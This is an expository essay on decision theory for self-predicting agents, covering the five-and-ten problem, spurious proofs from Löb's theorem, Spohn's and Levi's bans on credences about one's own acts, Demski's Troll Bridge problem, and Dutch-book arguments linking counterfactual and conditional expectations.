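A program could try to avoid division by using proofs instead of probabilities. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski describes the core idea of EDT as treating an act like new information, which the agent temporarily adds to what she knows to see what follows. A Bayesian does this by conditioning on the act, while a program that reasons by logic can add the act as an axiom and look for what it can then prove. This version of EDT never divides by zero, but it can go wrong in another way.

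Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code. The first, the universe, pays $5 if the agent takes the $5 and $10 if it takes the $10. The second, the agent, spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of this form:

"If the agent takes the $5, it gets x, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets y."

Here x and y can each be $0, $5 or $10. The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof of such a sentence in which x is greater than y, and otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though it seems that it should find no such proof and take the $10.

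Let P be the sentence "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0."

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. The agent finds the proof. Since $5 is more than $0, it takes the $5.
3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
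5. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so the agent's own proof system can reproduce it and prove "if P is provable, then P."
6. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P itself.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, concerns proof systems strong enough to reason about their own proofs. It holds that if such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P," it can also prove P. With □ for "it is provable that," this is

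□(□P → P) → □P.

Löb showed that a system can prove "if P is provable, then P" only when it can prove P anyway. For example, a system that proved "if '0 = 1' is provable, then 0 = 1" would also prove that 0 = 1. This is surprising because "if P is provable, then P" seems to mean only that the system is reliable, and one might expect a reliable system to prove this about every sentence, including false ones.

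The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P." If the system proves L, it also proves that L is provable, and from these two results it proves P. This reasoning can be carried out within the system, so the system proves "if L is provable, then P is provable." By assumption, it also proves "if P is provable, then P." From these two statements it proves "if L is provable, then P." This is equivalent to L, so the system proves L and therefore P.

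Löb's theorem covers proofs of any length, but the agent has to stop searching at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) provides a version for systems with limited memory and speed, and uses it to show that programs that can prove things about each other can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. So this style of reasoning isn't always harmful.

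Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof of P spurious, although it contains no logical error. P is true because the agent takes the $5, and the agent takes the $5 because it has proved P. A longer search would not help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof. The probability formula leaves the value of taking the $10 undefined, whereas someone who has proved that the agent takes the $5 can also prove, for any sum, that the agent gets that sum if it takes the $10.

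### The order of the search

The agent in this example does not treat the two bills alike, because it takes the $5 if it finds a certain kind of proof and the $10 if it doesn't. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge this and consider a fairer agent, which looks for any proof of what both acts yield and then chooses the act that yields more. Its choice depends on the order in which it checks proofs. If it starts with the shortest, it takes the $10, because the correct values follow easily from the universe's code.

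But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. If we rewrite the universe's code to be more complicated without changing its payoffs, the shortest proof will be a spurious one. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* also warns that the agent is not guaranteed to find the correct proof first. Two agents with the same goals and axioms could therefore take different bills only because they list proofs in a different order.

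The proof-searching procedure from Soares and Fallenstein's example with High, Med and Low does better here. It considers outcomes from best to worst and picks the first act that provably leads to the outcome under consideration. In the five-and-ten problem, it first looks for an act that provably yields $10, and taking the $10 provably does. If there were also a proof that taking the $5 yields $10, and the procedure checked that act first, it would take the $5 and get only $5. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so no such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent. The procedure therefore takes the $10 whichever act it checks first.

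This gives one answer, but the procedure has to determine whether a proof exists, which no computer can do in general. It also cannot handle acts whose outcomes depend on chance. It is reliable only when it evaluates its own options, and it could pick the wrong act in the earlier example, where the program always output Low.

### Whether a deliberating agent can predict herself

Philosophers were arguing about self-prediction long before anyone wrote these programs. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argues that a decision theory should not include probabilities for the acts an agent is choosing among, because they play no part in the decision. The agent compares what she expects from each act and picks the one she likes best, however probable it was. Spohn accepts that someone can say she is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter,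 but he takes her to mean that she is unlikely to face a situation in which shorts would be the best choice.

Spohn notes that this ban extends further than it seems to. Suppose the agent's credence in some event E depends on whether she does A. By the laws of probability,

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E ∣ not A)] / [P(E ∣ A) − P(E ∣ not A)].

So if she has a credence in E, she implicitly has one in A. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, a credence of 0.5 that box B is full implies a credence of (0.5 − 0.01)/(0.99 − 0.01) = 0.5 that she will take one box. If she is not allowed a credence about her choice, she is not allowed one about the box either. CDT can still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But in Death in Damascus it needs the man's credence about where Death is, so it would give no verdict under Spohn's ban.

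Isaac Levi reaches a similar conclusion from an argument about betting, which he restates in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). Suppose the agent prefers the $10 bill to the $5 bill, and someone offers her a bet that pays $1 if she takes the $10. She controls whether she wins, so she should be willing to pay any price up to $1 for the bet. If her credences match the odds at which she would bet, she must be certain that she will take the $10. Levi also thinks that an act isn't available to an agent who is certain that she won't perform it. The only acts available to her would then be rational ones, so principles of rational choice would never rule any of them out. He avoids this result by denying that she should have credences about her options, at least of the kind that determine expected utility.

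Levi was replying to *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, in which Rabinowicz objected that an agent might want to take the $10 and buy the bet together without wanting the bet on its own. Rabinowicz compares her to a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle, who may be willing to change lanes and accelerate but shouldn't accelerate if she doubts that she will change lanes. Levi answers that an agent who controls both the bet and the act has no room for such doubts, and that one who does not control the act isn't deliberating about it.

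Even if Levi is right about that, his argument depends on equating credences with betting odds. Rabinowicz accepts that an agent has no ordinary betting odds for her own acts, because offering her a bet gives her a new reason to act. He concludes that betting odds measure credence poorly here, which is more plausible than concluding that she has no credence. He also describes a way to measure it, in which the agent agrees to a price for a bet without any idea whether she will have to buy or sell it. Suppose her credence that she will do A is 0.7 and the bet pays $10 if she does. At a price of $6, buying is worth 0.7 × $10 − $6 = $1, but selling is worth −$1. Both are worth zero only at $7, so an agent who wants to avoid an expected loss will agree only to that price. Since she does not know which side of the bet she will be on, the agreement gives her no reason to do A or to avoid it.

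Rabinowicz adds that an agent can use credences about her acts to identify which options deserve her attention, and that such credences help to explain why the man in Damascus keeps changing his mind. Alan Hájek also defends them in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He argues that if Spohn and Levi were right, an agent would have gaps in her credences whenever she deliberated rationally, which would be a serious problem for the foundations of Bayesianism. Liu and Price, however, defend the ban by appealing to the way people reflect on their own present states of mind.

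If Spohn is right, the division in EDT's formula fails for every agent in every decision, not only for programs that know their own code. Spohn therefore rejects Richard Jeffrey's version of EDT and prefers Peter Fishburn's model, which gives the agent a separate probability function Pₐ for each act a. The expected utility of a is then Σₛ Pₐ(s) · U(a, s), which requires no division. But the model doesn't specify how the agent arrives at Pₐ. It could represent what she would believe on learning that she had chosen a, as in EDT, or what she thinks a would bring about, as in CDT. Rabinowicz thinks EDT could survive the ban in a similar way, by using credences in outcomes given acts but none in the acts themselves.

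If Rabinowicz and Hájek are right, EDT's original formula works whenever the agent gives each act a positive probability, but their arguments do not establish that she will. A weaker ban that excludes only credences of 0 and 1 would be enough for EDT, but Levi's version of it would not, because it requires only that the agent consider each option a serious possibility. He thinks a serious possibility can have probability zero, as when an endless series of fair coin tosses fails to settle at half heads.

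### Giving every act a small chance

Perhaps no agent should be certain of its choice. Even a program that knows its code perfectly could be running on faulty hardware. If so, EDT's formula never divides by zero, but its results can be strange.

Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will take the best act only if cosmic rays hit it. With the two bills, this could be a program that almost always takes the $5 and takes the $10 only when a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. Suppose the repair costs $100. Given that the program takes the $10, it ends up with $10 − $100 = −$90, so EDT recommends the $5. The chance of a cosmic ray cancels out in the division. Now suppose a second program almost always takes the $10 and takes the $5 only when damaged. By the same reasoning, EDT recommends the $10 to this program. EDT gives each program a definite answer, but the answer depends on what the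 program was already disposed to do. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* objects that an act's value should not be inferred from the fact that the agent chose it.

Uncertainty about the problem doesn't help much either. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent who is only 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof for the 95% case.

A programmer could instead make the agent try each act at random with some small probability, ε, which Demski and Garrabrant call epsilon-exploration. One way is to have the agent take a different act whenever it becomes too sure of its choice. If the agent faces the two bills often enough, it will sometimes take the $10 and revise its estimate when it gets $10. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as special and learn nothing about the others. In the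 five-and-ten problem, any positive value of ε eventually leads the agent to take the $10, so the answer does not depend on which value the programmer picks.

In other problems, an act has different consequences when the agent performs it at random than when the agent chooses it. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying to be a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would never steal. An occasional random theft might pay off, because the interviewer can't predict it or doesn't think one anomaly is worth punishing. The agent would learn from this that stealing is profitable, but an agent that regularly chose to steal would not get the job.

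Random exploration can also be dangerous. Demski points out that the agent would eventually press a button that destroyed the world, if there were one. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button each day, it would have about a 63% chance of pressing it within a million days. And exploration cannot help an agent that faces a decision only once, because it has no earlier results to learn from.

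### Conditional probabilities without division

Another option is to stop defining conditional probability as a ratio. Suppose a computer picks a number between 0 and 1 uniformly at random. The probability that it picks exactly ¼ is zero, but given that it does, the probability that the number is below ½ is 1. Hájek uses such cases to argue that conditional probabilities can have definite values where the ratio formula gives none. Philosophers and mathematicians have developed theories that take conditional probability as basic and agree with the ratio formula whenever the condition has positive probability.

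An EDT agent whose long habit makes her certain that she will take the $5 can then still believe that she would get $10 given that she took the $10. This belief is sensible, but the laws of probability do not require it. She could instead believe that she would get nothing, perhaps because she would only take the $10 if it were counterfeit. Rabinowicz's condition for coherence restricts conditional probabilities only where the act has a positive probability, so it allows either belief. To choose between them, she has to decide whether to give up her belief about her habits or her belief that the bill is genuine when she supposes that she takes the $10.

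What an agent believes about an option she knows she won't take often makes no difference to her decision. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone who knows that she will take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5. She still thinks taking the $5 would be a bad idea, and she takes the $10. Such beliefs do matter for someone who takes the $5 because of her strange beliefs about the $10.

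This approach is less useful for a program that has proved from its own code what it will do, because taking the other bill is then a logical contradiction. On the usual axioms for conditional probabilities taken as basic, everything has a probability of 1 given a contradiction, including getting $10 and getting nothing. To have useful values, the program would need an account of what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output, which FDT needs too.

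### Uncertainty about logical facts

A real program may have its full source code and still be unable to predict its output with certainty until it has finished running. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed a theory of this kind of uncertainty about logical truths, called logical induction. It works like a market in which simple programs, called traders, buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a mathematical sentence is true. The prices serve as credences. A logical inductor sets prices so that no trader with a feasible strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Over time, this makes its credences accurate in many ways, even about sentences not yet proved or refuted.

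An EDT agent that uses these credences can be unsure what it will do, so its conditional expectations are defined, but they may never become accurate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains how a trader can keep them wrong. Suppose a wealthy trader bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The agent believes the market and takes the $5. The bet was conditional on the agent taking the $10, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round. No other trader has enough money to move the price much.

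The agent's choice then depends on how much money each trader started with, which the market's designer chooses. This resembles a Bayesian's choice of prior, but evidence normally corrects a bad prior, and here the agent never collects that evidence. *Two Major Obstacles* considers adding epsilon-exploration, which would supply some evidence but has the drawbacks already described.

In discussing a puzzle called the Troll Bridge problem, Demski raises a further objection to relying on uncertainty about logic. Tying an agent's credences more closely to what it can prove improves them as beliefs but can make the agent's decisions much worse. It looks unprincipled to tie them less closely only where that helps the agent's decisions.

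### Forbidding the agent to predict itself

A programmer could also build Spohn and Levi's ban into the code. On one reading of the ban, suggested by Rabinowicz, the part of the mind that forms beliefs can predict the choice, but the part that chooses can't access the prediction. A program could have the same structure if its source code were hidden from the part that makes decisions. In the five-and-ten problem, that part would calculate from the universe's code that taking the $5 bill yields $5 and taking the $10 bill yields $10. It couldn't prove which bill it would take, so it would take the $10.

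This is a definite and correct answer, but hiding the code isn't always enough. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a predictor could tell the agent its forecast. An agent that knows the forecast is reliable can then work out its own choice. The ban would have to cover any evidence from which the agent could infer what it will do, including such forecasts.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an EDT agent's choice depends on which belief it gives up to comply with the ban on predicting itself. Suppose the agent can read its twin's code and work out what the twin will do. If it also knows that they will make the same choice, it can predict its own, so it has to give up one of these beliefs. If it gives up its prediction of the twin and keeps the belief that they will match, it cooperates, like an FDT agent. If it keeps the prediction and treats its own choice as independent, it defects, like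 a CDT agent.

EDT's supporters would want the agent to keep believing that the two choices match, because EDT relies on such correlations. The agent must then avoid predicting any program too similar to itself. When the other program is written in a different language, or is only a rough model of the agent, the programmer has to decide whether it is too similar. This leads to the question MacAskill raised against FDT of when two physical processes run the same algorithm.

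## The Troll Bridge problem

A troll guards a bridge that an agent wants to cross. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, the troll blows up the bridge with the agent on it. Otherwise the troll does nothing. The agent can instead wade through the stream, which is worse than crossing safely but much better than exploding. Demski sets out the problem in *Troll Bridge* and credits all of the results to Sam Eisenstat.

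In the first version, the agent is a program that acts only on what it can prove from Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If PA is inconsistent, it proves every statement, including that crossing is wise, so the troll counts crossing as a mistake in that case.

| What happens | Utility |
|---|---|
| The agent crosses and PA is consistent | 10 |
| The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent | −10 |
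| The agent wades | 0 |

Few mathematicians doubt that PA is consistent, so the bridge is almost certainly safe. The agent crosses if it finds a proof that crossing yields 10, and wades otherwise. This rule is a simple case of the proof-searching procedure with which an agent correctly takes the $10 bill in the five-and-ten problem.

### Why the agent wades

Let C be "the agent crosses" and U its utility. As before, □ means "it is provable that," here in PA, and ⊥ is a contradiction.

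1. Suppose that PA proves that crossing yields −10, and that the agent crosses. In symbols, □(C → U = −10) and C.
2. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing yields 10, so □(C → U = 10).
3. PA can retrace any computation that finishes, including the one that led the agent to cross, so □C.
4. PA therefore proves that the utility is both −10 and 10, so □⊥.
5. Since PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
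6. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10: □(C → U = −10) → (C → U = −10).
7. Steps 1 to 6 use only the code of the agent and the troll, so PA can prove step 6 itself. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that crossing yields −10: □(C → U = −10).
8. If the agent did cross, steps 2 to 4 would make PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, the agent wades: ¬C.

Demski objects to the agent's reason for wading, not to the wading itself. An agent that insists on proof could never establish that the bridge is safe, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system like PA cannot prove its own consistency. But he thinks the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, whereas it is certain of disaster and reasons as if its crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

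Eisenstat's original example, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has no troll and slightly different payoffs. He meant it as a counterexample to Scott Garrabrant's proposal for deriving counterfactuals from proof lengths. Roughly, if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not B," then B would be true if A were true. Suppose the agent checks only proofs up to length n. The length of the proof that crossing ends badly grows only logarithmically with n. Any proof that crossing ends well must be longer than n, since otherwise the agent would find it and cross. Garrabrant's proposal therefore implies that crossing would end badly.

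Eisenstat locates the mistake in the second step, which infers from the agent's crossing that its search for a proof succeeded. The inference is valid, but it runs from an effect back to its cause. Pearl's method for causal graphs blocks such inferences by cutting the arrows that lead into the act. Eisenstat notes that logic has no good equivalent yet.

### An agent that weighs risks

One might expect an agent with probabilities to do better, since it could accept a small risk of an explosion. Demski's second version gives the agent credences that respect logic, meaning that it is certain of whatever it can prove. The agent decides by three rules:

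- If it is certain that it will not cross, it crosses.
- If it is certain that it will cross, it wades.
- Otherwise, it takes the act with the higher expected utility conditional on taking it, and wades if there is a tie.

The first two rules are together called the chicken rule. They stop a consistent agent from being certain of its choice, so EDT's formula never divides by zero. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule, without weighing the merits of crossing.

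The proof is much like the first one. Suppose that PA proves that crossing yields −10, and that the agent crosses. The agent is certain of whatever PA proves, so if it gave crossing a positive probability, E(U ∣ C) would be −10, and it would have waded by the third rule, since wading is worth 0. It must therefore have crossed because of the first rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. Thus, if PA proves that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10, and by Löb's theorem PA proves that crossing yields −10. The agent therefore values crossing at −10 and wades.

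This looks like an obvious mistake. Conditional on crossing, the agent is certain of an explosion, however confident it is in its own logic. One would instead expect it to use q, its credence that it would be crossing for a bad reason, as the probability of an explosion. Crossing would then be worth 10(1 − q) − 10q, or 10 − 20q, which is 9.98 at q = 0.001. The agent would still wade if the explosion's payoff were only −0.000001, although crossing would then seem worthwhile even at q = 0.99.

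This can happen to an agent that doesn't know every logical truth, as long as it accepts the proofs it sees and eventually finds this one. Demski also considers a logical inductor that faces the bridge repeatedly and sometimes explores at random, with a troll that punishes random crossings too. The agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the proof and never choose to cross again.

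A learner that does no logical reasoning may also come to believe that the bridge is dangerous if the troll punishes random exploration. But a learner that starts out optimistic crosses from the beginning and keeps being rewarded. Demski thinks such cases miss the point, because he is worried about an agent that refuses to cross whatever its initial beliefs.

One reader objected that the argument depends on arbitrary details of the agent's code, such as its default action. Demski replied that the troll can be adapted to the agent. For instance, if the agent crosses when there is a tie, the troll can punish crossing because of a tie, and the proof works again. In any case, he finds it troubling that whether an agent acts sensibly should depend on its default action.

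In the Troll Bridge problem, EDT avoids indeterminacy only by giving a bad answer. Without something like the chicken rule, an agent that can predict itself may have no value for the act it rejects, or may reject it because of a spurious proof. The rule ensures that every act has a value, but the value of crossing the bridge is wrong. FDT doesn't clearly do better. An FDT agent would cross if it held the consistency of arithmetic fixed when supposing that its function outputs "cross," and would wade otherwise. FDT's supporters have no agreed account of counterpossibles that determines whether the agent should hold consistency fixed.

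### The smoking lesion in logical form

Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion," because it has the same structure without the contrived medical story.

| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden defect | A lesion | Inconsistent logic |
| Act that the defect encourages | Smoking | Crossing |
| Harm that the defect causes | Cancer | An explosion |
| EDT's reason for refraining | Smoking is evidence of the lesion | Crossing is evidence of inconsistency |

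In both the smoking lesion and Troll Bridge, the agent avoids an act because of what the act would reveal, although avoiding it does not remove the defect. But Eells's defense of EDT in the smoking lesion does not apply to Troll Bridge. It depends on the smoker noticing her craving, and the agent at the bridge has nothing similar to notice, because its only evidence of a defect is the crossing it is imagining.

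The correlations also have different origins. The link between smoking and cancer comes from facts about other people and would exist whatever the agent decided. At the bridge, crossing indicates a defect only because the agent refuses to cross when its logic is sound, and it refuses because crossing indicates a defect. Demski has defended EDT at length against other objections of this kind, but says those defenses fail here.

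### Readers who side with the agent

Several readers of *Troll Bridge* see nothing wrong with the agent's reasoning. One reader's restatement of the first proof sounds quite sensible. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up and the agent had better not cross.

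Demski agrees that this reasoning isn't obviously crazy, but he compares it to a bad way of thinking about chess. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. But she reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so she rejects the winning move. Demski thinks she should work out what the move leads to before deciding what it implies about her skill.

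The reader answers that a player whose skill varies from day to day has good reason to be careful with moves that attract her on her bad days. Demski concedes that it can be reasonable to expect more mistakes after a move that looks foolish, but he maintains that it is unreasonable if the move looks foolish *only* because the player expects mistakes after it.

That distinction gives different results for the two agents. The agent that requires proof has an independent reason to distrust itself if it crosses, since no sound argument could have persuaded it that the bridge was safe. Demski accepts that its reasoning may be closer to the careful chess player's. The agent that uses probabilities has no such reason. It could cross as a calculated risk, and only the proof itself suggests that crossing would be foolish.

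Another reader defends the agent by arguing that anyone who knew its code and saw it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic had failed and expect an explosion. The agent draws the same conclusion about itself, so it seems to understand correctly what kind of agent it is. A third reader and Demski both accept this inference for an observer, but not for an agent that is still deciding. The observer's prediction is accurate because the agent has already ruled out crossing for good reasons, and the agent cannot use that as a reason to rule it out.

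Some readers also suspect that the problem is rigged. If crossing for a bad reason meant crossing despite a proof that crossing is bad, the troll could defeat any agent, including one that ignores such proofs. Demski replies that the definition of a bad reason has to suit the theory under test, and that the theory's supporters should agree that the reason is bad. But some supporters of proof-based decision theory think that the agent really can control whether PA is consistent, and they don't accept that inconsistency shows the agent crossed for a bad reason.

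### Betting on one's own choice

Despite Troll Bridge, Demski argues in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones. The payoff it thinks it would get if it did an act should match the payoff it expects given that it does the act. Otherwise, a bookmaker could offer it a Dutch book, a series of bets that it accepts and that is certain to lose it money.

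His argument applies to any theory that uses counterfactuals, but Newcomb's problem is a convenient example. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and a CDT agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. Her credence that box B is full is then 0.5. She thinks one-boxing would get her $500,000 on average, but conditional on one-boxing she expects $990,000.

1. Before she chooses, the bookmaker offers her a bet for $200. If she takes one box, she receives a thousandth of the amount by which her winnings exceed $500,000, or pays a thousandth of the shortfall. If she takes both, the bet is void.
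2. She uses her conditional expectations to value the bet at 0.5 × ($990,000 − $500,000)/1,000 = $245, so she buys it.
3. As she chooses, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for $100. She now uses her counterfactual expectations. If she took one box, the bet would be worth nothing on average, and if she took both it would be void. Either way, she sells.
4. She has lost $100, whatever she does with the boxes.

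The bookmaker doesn't need to know what she will choose, and she learns nothing between the two offers that could justify changing her mind. In a related argument, *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which CDT loses money in expectation, and then extends it to a Dutch book over time.

A CDT agent can avoid Demski's bookmaker if she is certain that she will take both boxes, because the bet on one-boxing is then worthless to her and she won't buy it. Demski accepts that his argument covers only acts with a positive probability. He adds that CDT must also apply to people who are unsure what they will do, as most people are. But the restriction to positive probabilities means that the argument doesn't establish what an agent should expect from an act she is certain to reject. EDT doesn't define a value for such an act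 either.

A second objection is that the two expectations sometimes ought to differ. If a program takes the $10 bill only when a cosmic ray has damaged it, its expected payoff conditional on taking the $10 is −$90, but it would get $10 by choosing that bill. An agent that distinguishes its choices from its accidents might also keep a bet on taking the $10 after choosing the $5, since a cosmic ray could still strike, and so avoid the certain loss. Demski answers that agents prone to accidents don't strictly follow CDT, but that CDT still gives them bad advice about the bets.

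Others doubt Dutch book arguments themselves. These arguments assume that the bets change nothing else, which is questionable when the bets concern the agent's own choice. Demski addresses this by keeping the stakes small. One reader worries more generally about treating bettors as if they stood outside the world they bet on. Demski calls this position sensible, and says his case rests less on the force of the Dutch book than on how much he can explain while keeping such assumptions.

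### Counterfactuals that can ignore a proof

If the betting argument is right, it seems to favor EDT. Demski nevertheless describes Troll Bridge as "real and concerning." He tries to give the agent separate counterfactual expectations, which match its conditional expectations in practice but are not calculated from conditional probabilities, as they would be in EDT.

Suppose the agent begins with a counterfactual expectation of 10 for crossing and 0 for wading. Then suppose, as the proof requires, that PA proves that crossing yields −10. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing becomes very low, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10, so crossing still looks like a good idea and the agent crosses. The troll has nothing to punish, and the bridge survives. The proof's conclusion would therefore be false, Löb's theorem no longer applies, and PA does not prove that crossing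 yields −10. The conditional expectation can then be 10 as well. The two expectations would differ only in a situation that never arises.

A troll could instead punish any agent whose two expectations would differ in this way. Demski thinks that would be a different problem, because the troll would punish everyone who doesn't reason like an EDT agent. EDT agents don't cross, so nobody could cross safely, and refusing would no longer be a mistake.

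It is hard to say where the agent's counterfactual expectations come from. Demski considers a permissive version of CDT that lets these expectations be almost as subjective as a Bayesian's prior. The only firm requirement is that the agent's expectations about an act it performs must fit what actually happens. Such an agent can cross the bridge, but it may never learn from experience in Newcomb's problem. Suppose it repeatedly faces a perfect predictor, with $1 in the small box and up to $10 in the large one. It takes one box, finds $10, and concludes that taking both would have brought $11. It never sees what taking both would have brought on that occasion, so nothing forces it to give up this belief.

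Demski prefers a restrictive version, in which counterfactual expectations must approach the conditional ones as evidence accumulates but need not follow every proof. He had not worked out how to construct such an agent. One possibility, which he admits "sounds like a huge hack," is a special kind of bet on what happens if the agent crosses, refunded whenever it wades. In an ordinary market, a proof that crossing leads to disaster would settle the price at once, but here it would have no direct effect. Traders could profit from the proof only if the agent crossed and disaster followed.

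*Passing Troll Bridge* also relaxes the requirement that the agent's beliefs follow logic, but does so by modifying logical induction to limit how much a trader can buy at once. In an ordinary logical inductor, a trader could bet enormous sums on anything proved, so the agent would have to believe a proof that crossing leads to disaster. With the limit, the agent might continue to disbelieve such a proof and cross anyway, which again blocks the use of Löb's theorem. However, the limit also lets some traders exploit the market by making rapidly growing bets on questions already settled.

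A reader of *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that the problem returns if the agent's counterfactual reasoning uses some system X that resembles ordinary logic. The troll can then blow up the bridge when X is inconsistent, and the original proof works with X in place of PA. Demski agrees that the concern is serious. His proposal depends on making X too weak to support the proof, and he thinks an agent with the wrong initial beliefs could still end up wading.

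He also concedes that he has made crossing permissible, not required. He has no principle that makes wading irrational, so two agents with the same evidence could value crossing differently and both count as rational. Their valuations may eventually converge if they cross often enough, but not if they face the bridge only once. Part of the indeterminacy that EDT seemed to remove therefore returns as a choice between initial counterfactual beliefs.

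### Work since 2021

Demski's later work with others focuses on agents that cannot work out every logical consequence of what they know. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) criticize the usual theories of rational choice for assuming that an agent can settle every relevant mathematical question. That assumption is unrealistic when, for example, someone offers the agent a bet on a distant digit of pi.

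In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues return to conditional expectations. They study when an agent would have no wish to modify itself, and one version of UDT that they examine chooses its response to an observation o by this rule:

π\*(o) = argmaxₐ Eₚ(u ∣ π\*(o) = a).

Here π\* is the agent's policy, p is its prior and u is its utility. The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility conditional on its policy prescribing that act, and uses no separate counterfactual. Inside the expectation, π\* is only the agent's name for its own policy. As long as the agent does not know which policy that is, it can suppose without contradiction that the policy prescribes a different act.

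The paper cites Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem, which had obstructed earlier work on agents that reason by proof, does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This alone doesn't get an agent across the bridge, because the proof for a probabilistic agent applies Löb's theorem to PA and requires only that the agent's credences follow what PA proves.

The paper's results also assume that the agent's environment is fair. Demski and his co-authors explain that a fair problem may punish agents for what they do, but not for the details of how they think. The troll is unfair by this standard, because how it treats an agent who crosses depends on the agent's reasons. Newcomb's predictor would count as fair, because it rewards everyone it expects to take one box, however they reach that decision. EDT's supporters could therefore set Troll Bridge aside and still accept Newcomb's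 problem. But they would still have to explain the agent's reasoning, which is what interests Demski. In a comment on *Troll Bridge*, he says that simple examples, even outlandish ones, help to show how a theory's counterfactuals work.

Fairness would not determine what UDT recommends to an agent with limited computing power. UDT relies on the agent's prior, and Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything because it has not yet had time to reason. They want such an agent to act as if it had learned from further reasoning whenever that would help, and they conjecture that additional conditions on its beliefs would make it do so.

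## Causal decision theory under chance and under deterministic laws

A CDT agent can assign a value to an act she is certain she will not perform, because she asks what would happen if she performed it. EDT cannot do this without an addition to its formula. But the CDT agent's question may have no answer in two kinds of case. If an outcome depends on chance, there may be no fact about how it would have turned out. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the past and the laws fix her choice, and it is unclear what else would have been different if she had chosen otherwise.

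### The untaken bet

Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, describes a very bad bet. It costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads, so anyone who takes it loses either $99 or $100. Suppose that chance governs the coin, and that it is therefore indeterminate which sum the agent would lose. Then "if she took the bet, she would lose $99" is false, and so is "if she took the bet, she would lose $100." She gives each a credence of zero, and CDT's formula values the bet at

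0 × (−$99) + 0 × (−$100) = $0.

Declining is also worth $0, so taking the bet is permissible under the formula. If declining cost her $1, taking the bet would be required. The formula still produces a number despite the missing fact, so CDT still gives a verdict, but the number is absurd.

One repair is to accept conditional excluded middle, the principle that for any A and B, either B would be true if A were true, or B would be false if A were true. Robert Stalnaker defended the principle, and Gibbard and Harper built their version of CDT on it. If there is a particular sum that the agent would lose, but she doesn't know which, she can give each conditional a credence of one half, which makes the bet worth −$99.50.

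Fusco explains in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that Lewis rejected the principle because of cases like this one. On Lewis's account, what would have happened depends on the nearest world in which someone tosses the coin. If the coin is fair, a world where it lands heads seems exactly as near as one where it lands tails, but conditional excluded middle requires one of them to be nearer. Stalnaker's followers can answer that the principle is true on every sharpening (every admissible way of settling what is indeterminate), even though neither "heads" nor "tails" is true on all of them. Gallow points out that this isn't enough for CDT's formula, which needs one of the two conditionals to be true.

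Lewis instead changed the formula. In his version of CDT, the agent divides her credence among dependency hypotheses. Each hypothesis, K, states what the chances of the outcomes would be for every act she could perform. The value of an act a is

Σₖ P(K) · V(a, K),

where V(a, K) is the expected utility of a by the chances that K gives. If she is sure that the coin would have a one-half chance of landing heads, the bet is worth −$99.50. If she thinks it equally likely that the chance would be 0.9, which would make the bet worth −$99.10, she averages the two and gets −$99.30. She never has to ask how the coin would have landed.

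Brian Skyrms reached almost the same theory as Lewis. He thought ordinary counterfactuals were too ambiguous to base a theory on, so he used hypotheses that specify the factors outside the agent's influence. Those factors and her act together determine the chances. Gallow proves that Lewis's and Skyrms's formulas agree under fairly modest conditions.

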